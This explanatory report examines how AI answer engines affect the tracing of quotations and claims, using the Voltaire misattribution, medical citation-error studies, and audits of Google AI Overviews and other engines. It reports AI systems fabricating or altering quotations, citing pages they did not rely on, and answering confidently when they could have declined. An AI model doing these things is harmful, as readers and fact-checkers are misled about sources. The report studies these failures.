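# How AI answer engines change the verification work of historians, journalists and fact-checkers

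## How quotations and claims are traced to their sources

An answer engine is an AI system that answers a question in its own words, usually after searching the web, and cites some of the pages it found. Examples include chatbots with a search function and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Older search engines returned a list of pages for the user to read, while answer engines give a summary with a few links, so a user who wants to know where a statement came from has to work backwards from the summary.

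Tracing means following a quotation or claim back to the record where it first appears. That record, the primary source, may be a letter, a transcript, a recording or a dataset. Tracing is part of verification, which means establishing that a claim is true or a quotation authentic before relying on it or publishing it. Historians, journalists and fact-checkers verify things professionally, so if answer engines are weakening people's ability to trace sources, the damage should appear early in their work. These professions also dealt with bad citations and invented quotations long before AI, so current problems can be compared with earlier ones.

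### What each trade checks

A historian who finds a striking sentence in a document first asks about the document's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when and for whom, and who held it before it reached the archive. The historian then compares it with other records of the same event, preferably ones whose writers did not copy from each other. Dry administrative papers need this treatment as much as partisan memoirs do, because institutions choose what to write down and what to keep. Checking is harder with scans, because a change of ink or handwriting may not be visible and the software that turns page images into searchable text misreads letters.

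To confirm a quotation, a reporter goes back to the recording or transcript, or checks the words with the speaker. Journalists can often reach the speaker, which a historian of the eighteenth century cannot do. Some magazines also have a checker who took no part in writing the story. Swissinfo's *How a media industry under pressure does verification* describes one in Switzerland, herself a working journalist, who raises anything that looks wrong with the author and gives the author the benefit of the doubt.

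Independent fact-checkers, such as those at Snopes in the United States and Demagog in Poland, check claims that others have made publicly. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study with ten fact-checking professionals, distinguishes this from the in-house checking that news organisations do before publication. Following earlier research, it divides the job into four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing up the result. A fact-checker often sees a claim after many people have repeated it, so the search for evidence includes finding out who made it first and in what form. The write-up sets out the evidence, which readers can check if they doubt the verdict.

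### A line Voltaire never wrote

One of the best-known sentences that people credit to Voltaire is "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ...". Gregory Sullivan, a former computer science researcher who writes as Garson O'Toole, looks for the origins of famous sayings on the website Quote Investigator. The site's article on this sentence, *I Disapprove of What You Say* (2019), gives its history in print, with page numbers.

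The 1968 edition of *Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* marked the line credited to Voltaire "Attributed", and a footnote suggested a probable source, his letter to a M. le Riche dated February 6, 1770. The footnote relied on a 1963 collection of French quotations by Norbert Guterman. Guterman's book has a French version of the line, addressed to an abbé, but gives no citation for it. The 1770 letter is the citation for the entry just above, a remark about God and big battalions, and the editors of *Bartlett's* mistakenly matched it to the entry below. Fred Shapiro, who edits Yale's dictionary of quotations, reported in *Voltaire's quote?* (2006) that he found no such line in the letter or anywhere else in Voltaire's writings.

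The origin of the French wording is still unclear. The earliest printing known to O'Toole (2015), in *Voltaire and a famous misquotation (French version)*, was in a memoir by Douglas Young, published in 1950, 172 years after Voltaire's death. Young recalled hearing the Italian writer Ignazio Silone use the wording in a speech. O'Toole could see only fragments of the page on Google Books, so he asked a mailing list for help getting the book, and scans from a Harvard library later confirmed the text.

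The line appeared in English even earlier. *Collier's* magazine printed it in 1922, and a newspaper in Aberdeen, South Dakota, printed it in June 1920. In a book about France, also published in 1920, Robert Dell called it a famous sentence from Voltaire's letter to Helvétius, the philosopher whose book *On the Mind* the French authorities had burned. Dell gave no date for the letter. All three printings add a word, so that the speaker "wholly" disapproves or disagrees. That word also appears in a 1919 edition of Voltaire's letters by the English historian Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who published as S. G. Tallentyre. Hall called the sentence a "Voltairean principle" and placed it in her own commentary on a letter from Voltaire to Helvétius. Dell, or someone he relied on, probably saw the sentence next to the letter and mistook it for part of the text.

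The last source in the chain is Hall's earlier book, *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906), in which she described Voltaire's reaction to the burning. She put one remark in quotation marks and wrote that he "had exclaimed" it. She also put the famous sentence in quotation marks, but followed it with the words "was his attitude now". It was her summary of what he thought. When Burdette Kinne, a scholar at Columbia University, asked her about it, she replied in a 1939 letter that the expression was her own and "should not have been put in inverted commas". Kinne published the letter in 1943.

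The error began in 1906 with a pair of quotation marks. Dell's book attributed the sentence to a letter, and *Bartlett's* attributed it to a different letter, with a date. The attribution gained detail as it moved further from anything Voltaire wrote, and by 1968 Hall's disclaimer had been in print for 25 years. Anyone who checked several reference works could have found them in agreement, since some had repeated the same mistaken footnote. This is circular sourcing, which is apparent confirmation by several sources that all derive from one another or from one unsupported statement. O'Toole has since collected ten common ways in which misquotations form, including one he calls "ventriloquy", according to Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*. The label fits Hall's sentence well, because she put Voltaire's view in her own words and later readers took them for his.

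This search combined the methods of all three trades. O'Toole established which book each wording came from, Kinne asked the living author, and the published article lists each item and whether someone saw it on paper, in a scan or online. But a search like this rarely proves that a person never said something. Quote Investigator (2017) reports no substantive evidence that Einstein said the line about insanity and repeating the same thing, which people usually credit to him. The earliest strong match it reports is in a Knoxville newspaper from October 1981, but an older printing could still turn up.

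### How often people get it wrong

Ordinary published citations are a fairer benchmark for answer engines than the work of a scholar with weeks to spare and a Harvard library at hand. The best figures on citation accuracy come from medicine, where researchers have been checking each other's references since the 1980s. In that literature, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. A cited page supports a claim if it states or clearly implies the claim, whether or not the claim is true. A quotation error occurs when the cited page doesn't support the claim.

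In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. One of the first studies, in 1985, found authors claiming that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing sources that did not mention the syndrome. One minor error it found was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references were wrong in some way and 11.9 percent seriously wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and got lower estimates of 16.9 and 8.0 percent. The drop comes from a change in how the error rate was calculated. Articles cite the average reference about 1.56 times, and many studies had divided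 the number of errors by the number of references. Suppose an article has 100 references, cites them 156 times in all, and gets 25 of those citations wrong. Dividing by references gives an error rate of 25 percent, while dividing by citations gives 16 percent. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the original 28 studies by dividing by citations, they got 17.0 percent. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already made the same correction and got 14.5 percent.

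Individual studies vary widely around these averages, and by the 2025 review's calculation, a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. The true average may also be higher than 16.9 percent, because the reviewers had to estimate the number of citations for 22 of the studies, and the other 24 averaged 21.5 percent. The finding that error rates showed no trend over four decades does seem solid. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so hardly any author in the sample could have used a chatbot.

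Roughly one human citation in six, then, is wrong to some degree, and one in twelve is of no use for the claim it accompanies. People who evaluate AI systems would treat this as a measure of citation precision, the share of an answer's citations that support its statements. They also measure citation recall, the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support. There is no human baseline for recall in medicine, because none of the studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed counted claims that lacked a needed reference.

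Researchers check newspaper accuracy with a method Mitchell Charnley devised in 1936, in which they send a published story to someone it cites and ask what is wrong with it. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, sent 1,000 stories from five Swiss regional papers and compared the replies with Maier's earlier results from 14 American papers. The people cited found at least one factual error in 60 percent of the Swiss stories and 48 percent of the American ones. They reported a misquotation in 26.5 percent of the Swiss stories and 21.0 percent of the American ones.

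Those misquotation figures may be too high. Nobody compared the printed words with a recording, and a politician who regrets a remark has a reason to call it a misquotation. About half of the Swiss recipients and a third of the Americans did not reply, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Earlier research that Porlezza and colleagues review found that reporters and their sources often disagreed about whether an error had occurred. Still, even if half the complaints were groundless, about one story in ten would contain a misquotation. According to Slate, Maier later found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2 percent of their flawed stories, and that 130 people who asked for a correction obtained a total of four.

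### How an answer engine produces a cited answer

The system sends the user's question to a search index, either as written or after a language model has rewritten it as several narrower searches. The index returns a ranked list of pages. Warren and colleagues point out that standard search engines rank pages by relevance rather than reliability. A popular page of quotations can easily outrank a 1943 article in a philology journal.

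Whole pages are often too long to use, so the system cuts them into passages and selects a few. A common method turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. It then keeps the passages whose vectors make the smallest angle with the query's. This selection can remove context. In an article like Quote Investigator's, the paragraph that reproduces Dell's claim about a letter to Helvétius closely matches a question about Voltaire's letter, but the paragraph that refutes the claim may be several screens away and may not be selected.

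A language model then receives the question and the selected passages and generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to the probability it assigns given the preceding text. The passages make an answer that agrees with them more likely but do not usually guarantee one, and the model can mix in material from its training. Ordinary generation also does not ensure that text in quotation marks matches the passage exactly.

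In some answer engines, the model writes a citation marker as it produces each sentence. In others, a separate program compares the finished sentences with the source passages and links each sentence to the closest match. A link added afterwards shows only that a page resembles the sentence, whereas a conscientious historian's footnote records what the historian read before writing it.

When a chatbot answers from memory, it doesn't retrieve any pages. Its model generates text from patterns stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If the user asks for references, the model generates them the same way, so a plausible author, title and page number may not match any existing work. Many chatbots search for some questions and answer others from memory, so a user who cares about sources has to notice whether the chatbot searched.

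### Accuracy and traceability

Whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether it can be traced to its source. Suppose someone asks an answer engine who wrote "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ..." The engine correctly names Evelyn Beatrice Hall in 1906, but links to a general biography of Voltaire that never mentions the sentence. A reader who follows the link is no closer to finding Hall's book and may even conclude that the answer was wrong.

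Now suppose the reply names Voltaire's letter of February 6, 1770, and links to a web page that reproduces the footnote from *Bartlett's*. The page fully supports the statement, so an evaluator who checked only whether the two matched would give full marks, even though the statement is false and the page repeats an old misreading. Baethge and Jergas raise the same caveat about their medical data, noting that a correct citation of an invalid study still leaves the reader with an unreliable fact.

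A test that only grades answers as right or wrong will miss a useless link. Checking whether the linked page supports the answer can reveal that problem, but not an error copied accurately from the page. A false answer with a good link is often easier to put right than a useless link, because the page gives the reader somewhere to look next. A reader could follow the footnote to Guterman and discover that the citation belonged to the remark about battalions, whereas the biography of Voltaire does not lead to any particular source.

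### The argument that tracing is eroding

The case that answer engines weaken people's ability to trace claims has six premises.

1. The citations in answer engines' replies often fail to support the statements beside them.
2. Answer engines change quotations. They produce altered quotations, which keep the quotation marks around a real statement while changing its wording, and fabricated quotations, which the named person never said or wrote.
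3. Professional checks, such as those of editors and publishers, miss these errors.
4. The added work of catching them falls on people whose capacity is not growing.
5. Errors that slip through enter the record, in articles, books and web pages, where later writers and later AI systems cite them again.
6. Readers rarely open the sources, so few people outside the trades are in a position to notice.

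If all six premises are true, it follows fairly directly that a growing share of what people read would not trace back to any primary source, and that fewer people would find this out. Any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections test each one separately.

Some effects of AI answer engines on verification are harder to establish than they look, because people make similar errors without AI. Auditors have found many unsupported citations in AI answers, but medical authors produce them too. An answer engine that failed at the human rate would make tracing harder only if it produced far more citations than people do, or if its failures were harder to spot. Reference works also spread a false date for Voltaire's supposed letter without AI, so the effect of answer engines on re-citation depends on whether they spread errors faster or further. Warren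 and colleagues cite a report that the number of fact-checking projects worldwide had levelled off and then fell in 2024, and they describe projects short of money and under political pressure. Checkers would therefore be scarce even if answer engines were flawless. That scarcity also motivates research on scalable oversight, which develops methods to help people judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided.

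The rival view is that the same tools make tracing easier. O'Toole found the 1950 memoir because Google had scanned it. Before that, somebody would have had to read the right page of an obscure travel book and remember it. An answer engine can search more widely, by meaning as well as exact wording and in French as well as English. The gain could be even larger in checking citations. Baethge and Jergas recommend spot checks by editors and reviewers and suggest that both consider using AI to check references. An editor with time to look up five references out of fifty might have software compare all fifty with their sources and then read only the doubtful ones. Baethge and Jergas also warn that AI systems that depend on the written record may pass on the errors already in it.

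Both views could be right about different people. A researcher may trace more than before by asking an answer engine for the earliest printing of a sentence and then getting the book, while someone who asks only who said it and stops at the reply may trace less. The second person would also have less reason to learn that Hall wrote to Kinne.

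## Whether a cited page supports the answer

The first premise is that citations in answer engines' replies often fail to support the statements beside them. Measuring how often this happens requires a counting rule, because an answer can cite the wrong page or no page, and a page can support only part of a statement. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) provides a rule by defining citation precision and citation recall.

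### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu and colleagues had annotators put "According to the cited pages" in front of a statement and judge whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. If so, the citations fully support the statement. Almost every statement about the world needs a source under this rule, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Annotators skipped only things like questions to the user and an engine's remarks about itself.

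Citation recall starts from the statements:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

Citation precision starts from the links:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in the answer, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Without $T_{ps}$, the measure would penalise an engine for combining two pages.

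Suppose someone asks who wrote "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ...", and an engine gives this answer, which has four statements and five citations.

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in a book published in 1906. | Page A gives the author, book and year. Page B, a biography of Voltaire, never mentions the sentence. | A full, B none |
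| She published as S. G. Tallentyre and later said the words were her own. | Page C gives only the pen name. Page D gives only her later letter. | C and D partial, full together |
| The French authorities burned Helvétius's book in 1759. | Page E describes the burning but gives no year. | E partial |
| Reference books went on crediting Voltaire. | No citation | None |

The citations fully support the first two statements, so recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. Pages A, C and D count towards precision, which is 3/5, or 60 percent. Both scores are low even though all four statements are true.

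Either measure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An engine that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall but almost no precision, while one that gave a single accurate citation and left its other statements uncited would have perfect precision but low recall.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). About one citation in four therefore failed, compared with roughly one in six in the medical articles that Baethge and Jergas reviewed. Answers that annotators found more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because some engines copied closely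 from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but often left the answer irrelevant to the query. These scores describe products that ran on much weaker models than today's.

### Links attached after the text is written

Precision and recall compare a finished sentence with a page, so they can't show whether the page had any part in producing the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the page when generating the statement.

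Links that a separate program adds to finished sentences cannot be faithful in this sense. In the simplest design, generate-then-retrieve, the model writes the whole answer from memory before the search for pages begins. A model that adds citations as it writes may cite faithfully, but is not guaranteed to.

A language model will answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, even if it is given no pages. Given one page stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's night-life, it may cite the first because that page agrees with the answer it would have given anyway. It may also cite the second because the word "Berlin" appears there. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57 percent of citations.

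Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They gave a model a question and five passages, and it answered with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the original passage in place, and ran the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

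The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. In a control run with the same passages but without the pasted words, the citation almost never moved. Khan and Bhuyan also criticise the earlier experiment for counting only the answers in which the pasted words reappeared, since a model often repeats its own wording. The two studies used different models too, so the gap between 57 percent and these lower figures has more than one possible cause.

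Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their experiment can't establish that rate. It measures how easily planted matching words can pull a citation to the wrong page, and in ordinary use nobody plants them. Even when a citation didn't move, the page may only have happened to match something the model would have written anyway. The mechanism still seems real, and pages about the same subject share many phrases without any planting. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same starting model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the starting model, and the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

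Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial engine, because they don't control which passages it sees. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, used a cruder method, scoring from 0 to 1 how much each cited page had in common with the answer. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, and those cited by Google and Perplexity about 0.06. However, ChatGPT cited about seven pages per question, Google 12 and Perplexity 16, and an answer that draws on more pages will resemble each of them less.

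A link added after the answer is written is also weak confirmation of it, because the search was for pages that agree. If a model repeated the mistaken *Bartlett's* footnote from memory, a search for matching pages would easily find one.

### A test with news excerpts

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only whether eight answer engines could trace news excerpts to their sources. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every engine for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published the findings as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

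The engines answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 percent. Grok 3's replies to its 200 queries included 154 links that led to error pages. Some engines linked to a copy of the article on another site, as Perplexity Pro did for three of its ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts. Unlike an error page, a copy at least lets a reader check the words.

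Comparing these results with Google's is unfair to the engines, because the researchers used only excerpts that Google could find. Some publishers had also blocked the engines' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. But an engine that can't find an article can say so, and few did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The researchers ran each query once and warn that a second run would probably have given different replies.

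Dead links are no longer a general problem, at least in Google's AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected thousands of overviews in March and April 2026 and captured text from more than 99 percent of the cited pages they tried. Zhang and colleagues could download only 76 percent of the pages that ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity cited, but a download can fail even when the address is correct, because some sites block automated visitors.

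There are also newer figures on guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them 3,000 open-answer questions that probe factual recall. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and on the new version of the test Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 percent.

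A low rate doesn't mean that a model can recall many facts. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79 percent of answers correct, and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 67. About 12 percent of its answers were therefore wrong, so it guessed on somewhat more than half of the 21 percent that it did not get right. It makes few errors because it can recall many facts, whereas the two Gemini models more often decline to answer. Declining is more useful to someone trying to trace a claim, because the person then knows to look elsewhere. These results cover only answers from memory, so they don't show how the same models would do on the Tow Center's excerpts with a search engine.

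### Oumi's study of AI Overviews

The most widely reported figures on whether cited pages support the answer come from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. It studied Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the company's account. The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives the dates and size of the test. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when a model called Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

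The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. For each one, Oumi's software took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and followed the links. Most links in AI Overviews point to a particular fragment of a page, and Oumi analysed an overview only if all its links did so and the software could find every fragment. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the fragments supported each claim.

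Oumi could assess 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews in this way. About 91 percent were correct, but only 39 percent (630) were both correct and fully supported. Another 842 answered the question correctly but contained at least one claim that the fragments did not support. The fragments supported 67 percent of the 4,876 individual claims in the overviews.

The gap between 67 and 39 percent arises mostly because one unsupported claim was enough to fail an overview, and overviews contained three claims on average. If each claim had a 67 percent chance of support, independently of the others, only $0.67^3$, or 30 percent, of three-claim overviews would pass. The unsupported claim could also be something other than the answer to the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but the date of his death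 incorrectly.

Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook post by his daughter that gave no opening date, another was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The *Times* established the date from a primary source, a report that Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* published the day after the museum opened on May 11, 1986. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

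### Whether support fell as accuracy rose

Oumi also found that Google's answers became more accurate with Gemini 3 while their sources supported them less. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent across the whole set of searches, far more than chance would produce in a test of that size. The finding about support, however, is based on only 158 questions, the ones for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations from both rounds.

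| Outcome for the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

In Webb's diagram, as in this table, each column adds up to 100 percent, so 37 and 56 percent are shares of all 158 questions. The *Times*, Search Engine Land and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* described them as shares of the correct answers. Those shares would be about 42 percent (37/89) and 60 percent (56/94). The mistake makes little difference to the trend. The claim that more than half of Gemini 3's correct answers lacked full support still holds, since in the larger sample the figure was 842 out of 1,472, or 57 percent.

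Could a rise of 19 points be chance? If the two rounds were separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{158} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{158}} \approx 0.055$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 30 points. In fact both rounds used the same questions, so the true interval depends on how far the two models failed on the same ones. That would usually make it narrower. In the least favourable case, with as little overlap as the percentages allow, it would run from about 4 to 34 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

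The selection of questions is a bigger worry. The 158 questions, less than 4 percent of the set, are the ones for which every link in both rounds led to a fragment that the software could find. Because Oumi did not choose them at random, other questions might show a different trend.

Longer answers could also have produced the drop. With 67 percent support for each claim, an overview with two claims would pass 45 percent of the time, and one with three claims would pass 30 percent of the time. An engine that added one more claim to each answer would score much lower, even if its citations were as good as before. Webb reports the number of claims for Gemini 3 but not for Gemini 2, so his figures can't rule this out.

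### Objections to the Oumi study

Google's spokesman Ned Adriance told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". He complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions are unlike what people actually search for. The wrong answers matter little for support, because Oumi measured it by comparing each overview with its sources, not with the answer key. They matter more for the 91 percent accuracy figure. But Google has its own corrected version of the benchmark, with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb says Gemini models score within about three points on the two versions.

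The second complaint is stronger. The Decoder points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round, and designed the set for models without internet access. Obscure questions may well have fewer good pages to cite. Oumi's results are a fair guide to hard factual lookups, which fact-checkers do fairly often, but not to Google searches in general.

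Oumi also sells a platform, which Webb's account advertises several times. HallOumi++ was not public when he wrote it, so outsiders could not rerun the judgments. People at Oumi checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. But with only 25 overviews, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no errors even if the judge had wrongly assessed one in ten.

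Better evidence on the judge comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, who used the public HallOumi model in their own audit. They judged 100 statements by hand and found support for 67 of them, while HallOumi found support for only 54. It had rejected 16 statements that people accepted and accepted three that people rejected. So it recognised about 76 percent of supported statements and wrongly passed about 9 percent of unsupported ones. If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates, the true share of supported claims in Oumi's study, $p$, would satisfy

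$$0.67 = 0.76p + 0.09(1 - p)$$

which gives about 86 percent. That is probably too generous, because HallOumi++ is a later and, by Oumi's account, more accurate version, and Agnoli and colleagues were judging health advice. But it shows how much depends on the judge. An error that is barely noticeable in a single verdict could more than halve the estimated number of unsupported claims.

Oumi's use of fragments probably lowered its figures as well. HallOumi++ received only the cited fragment, the page title and the web address. If Google linked to one paragraph and the evidence was two paragraphs further down, the claim counted as unsupported, even though a reader who followed the link could have found the evidence. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text on the page, or sources that the overview did not list. Liu and colleagues define support in terms of the cited page,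 so some of Oumi's failures would count as successes under their definition.

### Later audits

Xu and colleagues avoided two of these problems by using trending searches instead of a benchmark and comparing each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Over 40 days they sent Google 55,393 queries and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and checked each one against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. This includes 7.0 percent that no cited page mentioned, 2.7 percent that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4 percent on which the cited pages disagreed with each other. In one contradiction, an overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, while a page it cited described a flight around the Moon that would not enter orbit.

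Agnoli and colleagues, at Northwestern University, asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got much worse results. HallOumi classified 47.1 percent of the statements that had a readable citation as supported. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the researchers put the figure at 56.7 percent (confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6 percent). In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

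| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews collected | February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions averaging 44 words |
| Text compared with the claim | Cited fragments | Every page that the overview cites | Pages attached to the statement |
| Claims with support | 67% | 89% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

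These figures use a looser standard than citation recall. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in an overview's list, which had a median of eight pages, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it didn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to each statement, but left out the 4,996 factual statements in their sample that had no citation. Counting those as failures, as Liu and colleagues would, reduces the corrected figure from 57 to about 40 percent.

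The stricter rule about which pages count probably explains part of the gap between the two later audits, and the difference between their judges may explain more. Xu and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98, whereas HallOumi's verdicts matched people's on 81 of 100 before correction for its bias. Nobody has yet run both judges on the same overviews. Subject matter does not explain the gap, because health had the best record of any category in Xu and colleagues' sample, with 94.8 percent of claims supported, although the category contained only 74 overviews. Question length does not seem to be the main cause either, since Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions did not change when they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

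The 11 percent figure also has weaknesses, most of which make it too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5 percent. Weather forecasts also counted against Google when a page changed between the search and the check. But the model that extracted the claims missed about 17 percent of the facts in a hand-checked sample, and half of the queries were about sport.

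Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in 41.9 percent of overviews, close to Oumi's 39 percent for answers that were both correct and fully supported. Yet they found support for 89 percent of individual claims, against Oumi's 67 percent. Their overviews had about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's answers, so each overview had more chances to include an unsupported claim. The share of fully supported answers therefore depends heavily on how long the answers are and how finely the auditor divides them into claims.

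These results leave the first premise true but less alarming than the headlines suggest. Medical authors' citations are wrong to some degree about 17 percent of the time. AI Overviews would do about as well or better if 11 percent of their claims were unsupported, but much worse if 43 percent were. The low-end comparison favors Google, because a medical author has to cite the right paper for each claim, while Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page on the list supported it.

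Even when cited pages usually support the answers, a citation is not evidence that an answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no correlation between how well the pages supported an answer and how accurate and complete the answer was. Overviews without citations earned 40.4 percent of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2 percent. The model may have produced much of the advice from its training and added the links afterwards, although the researchers could not test that explanation.

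## Whether AI answers quote people accurately

A cited page can support a claim in different words, but readers expect a quotation to give the speaker's exact words. The argument's second premise is that answer engines change what people said or make it up. The audits of AI Overviews did not test this premise, because they compared claims with pages without checking the wording. The best evidence comes from a study that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published in October 2025.

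### Kinds of quotation error

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors researchers found, distinguishes fabricated quotations from altered ones and from real ones credited to the wrong speaker. A paraphrase can also end up in quotation marks, as Hall's summary of Voltaire did, and an accurate quotation can mislead when taken out of context. Searching for the exact words is the quickest way to check any quotation, but it works much better for some of these errors than for others.

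| Error | Example | What a search for the exact words finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson, and BBC journalists could not find the words anywhere. | Nothing, unless other pages have already copied the quotation |
| Altered | Perplexity quoted a statement that EU membership criteria "remain unmet". The original wording was that they "are not up for negotiation". | Nothing for the full sentence, though a search for part of it may find the original |
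| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it. | A match, so the checker has to read who was speaking |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | ChatGPT had Justin Trudeau denouncing a "stupid trade war". | Often a match, in reports that paraphrased the speaker |
| Missing context | Perplexity quoted a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance and described the person only as a commentator. | A match, because the wording can be perfect |

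Even a search that finds nothing does not prove that a quotation was fabricated. The words may exist only in a recording or behind a paywall, or the speaker may have used another language. The EBU's guide lists as fabricated a phrase that Gemini quoted about Viktor Orbán, "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", because it did not appear in the source Gemini cited. But a phrase missing from one page could be a real quotation with the wrong link. The evidence was stronger in the Birmingham case, where the journalists also looked elsewhere.

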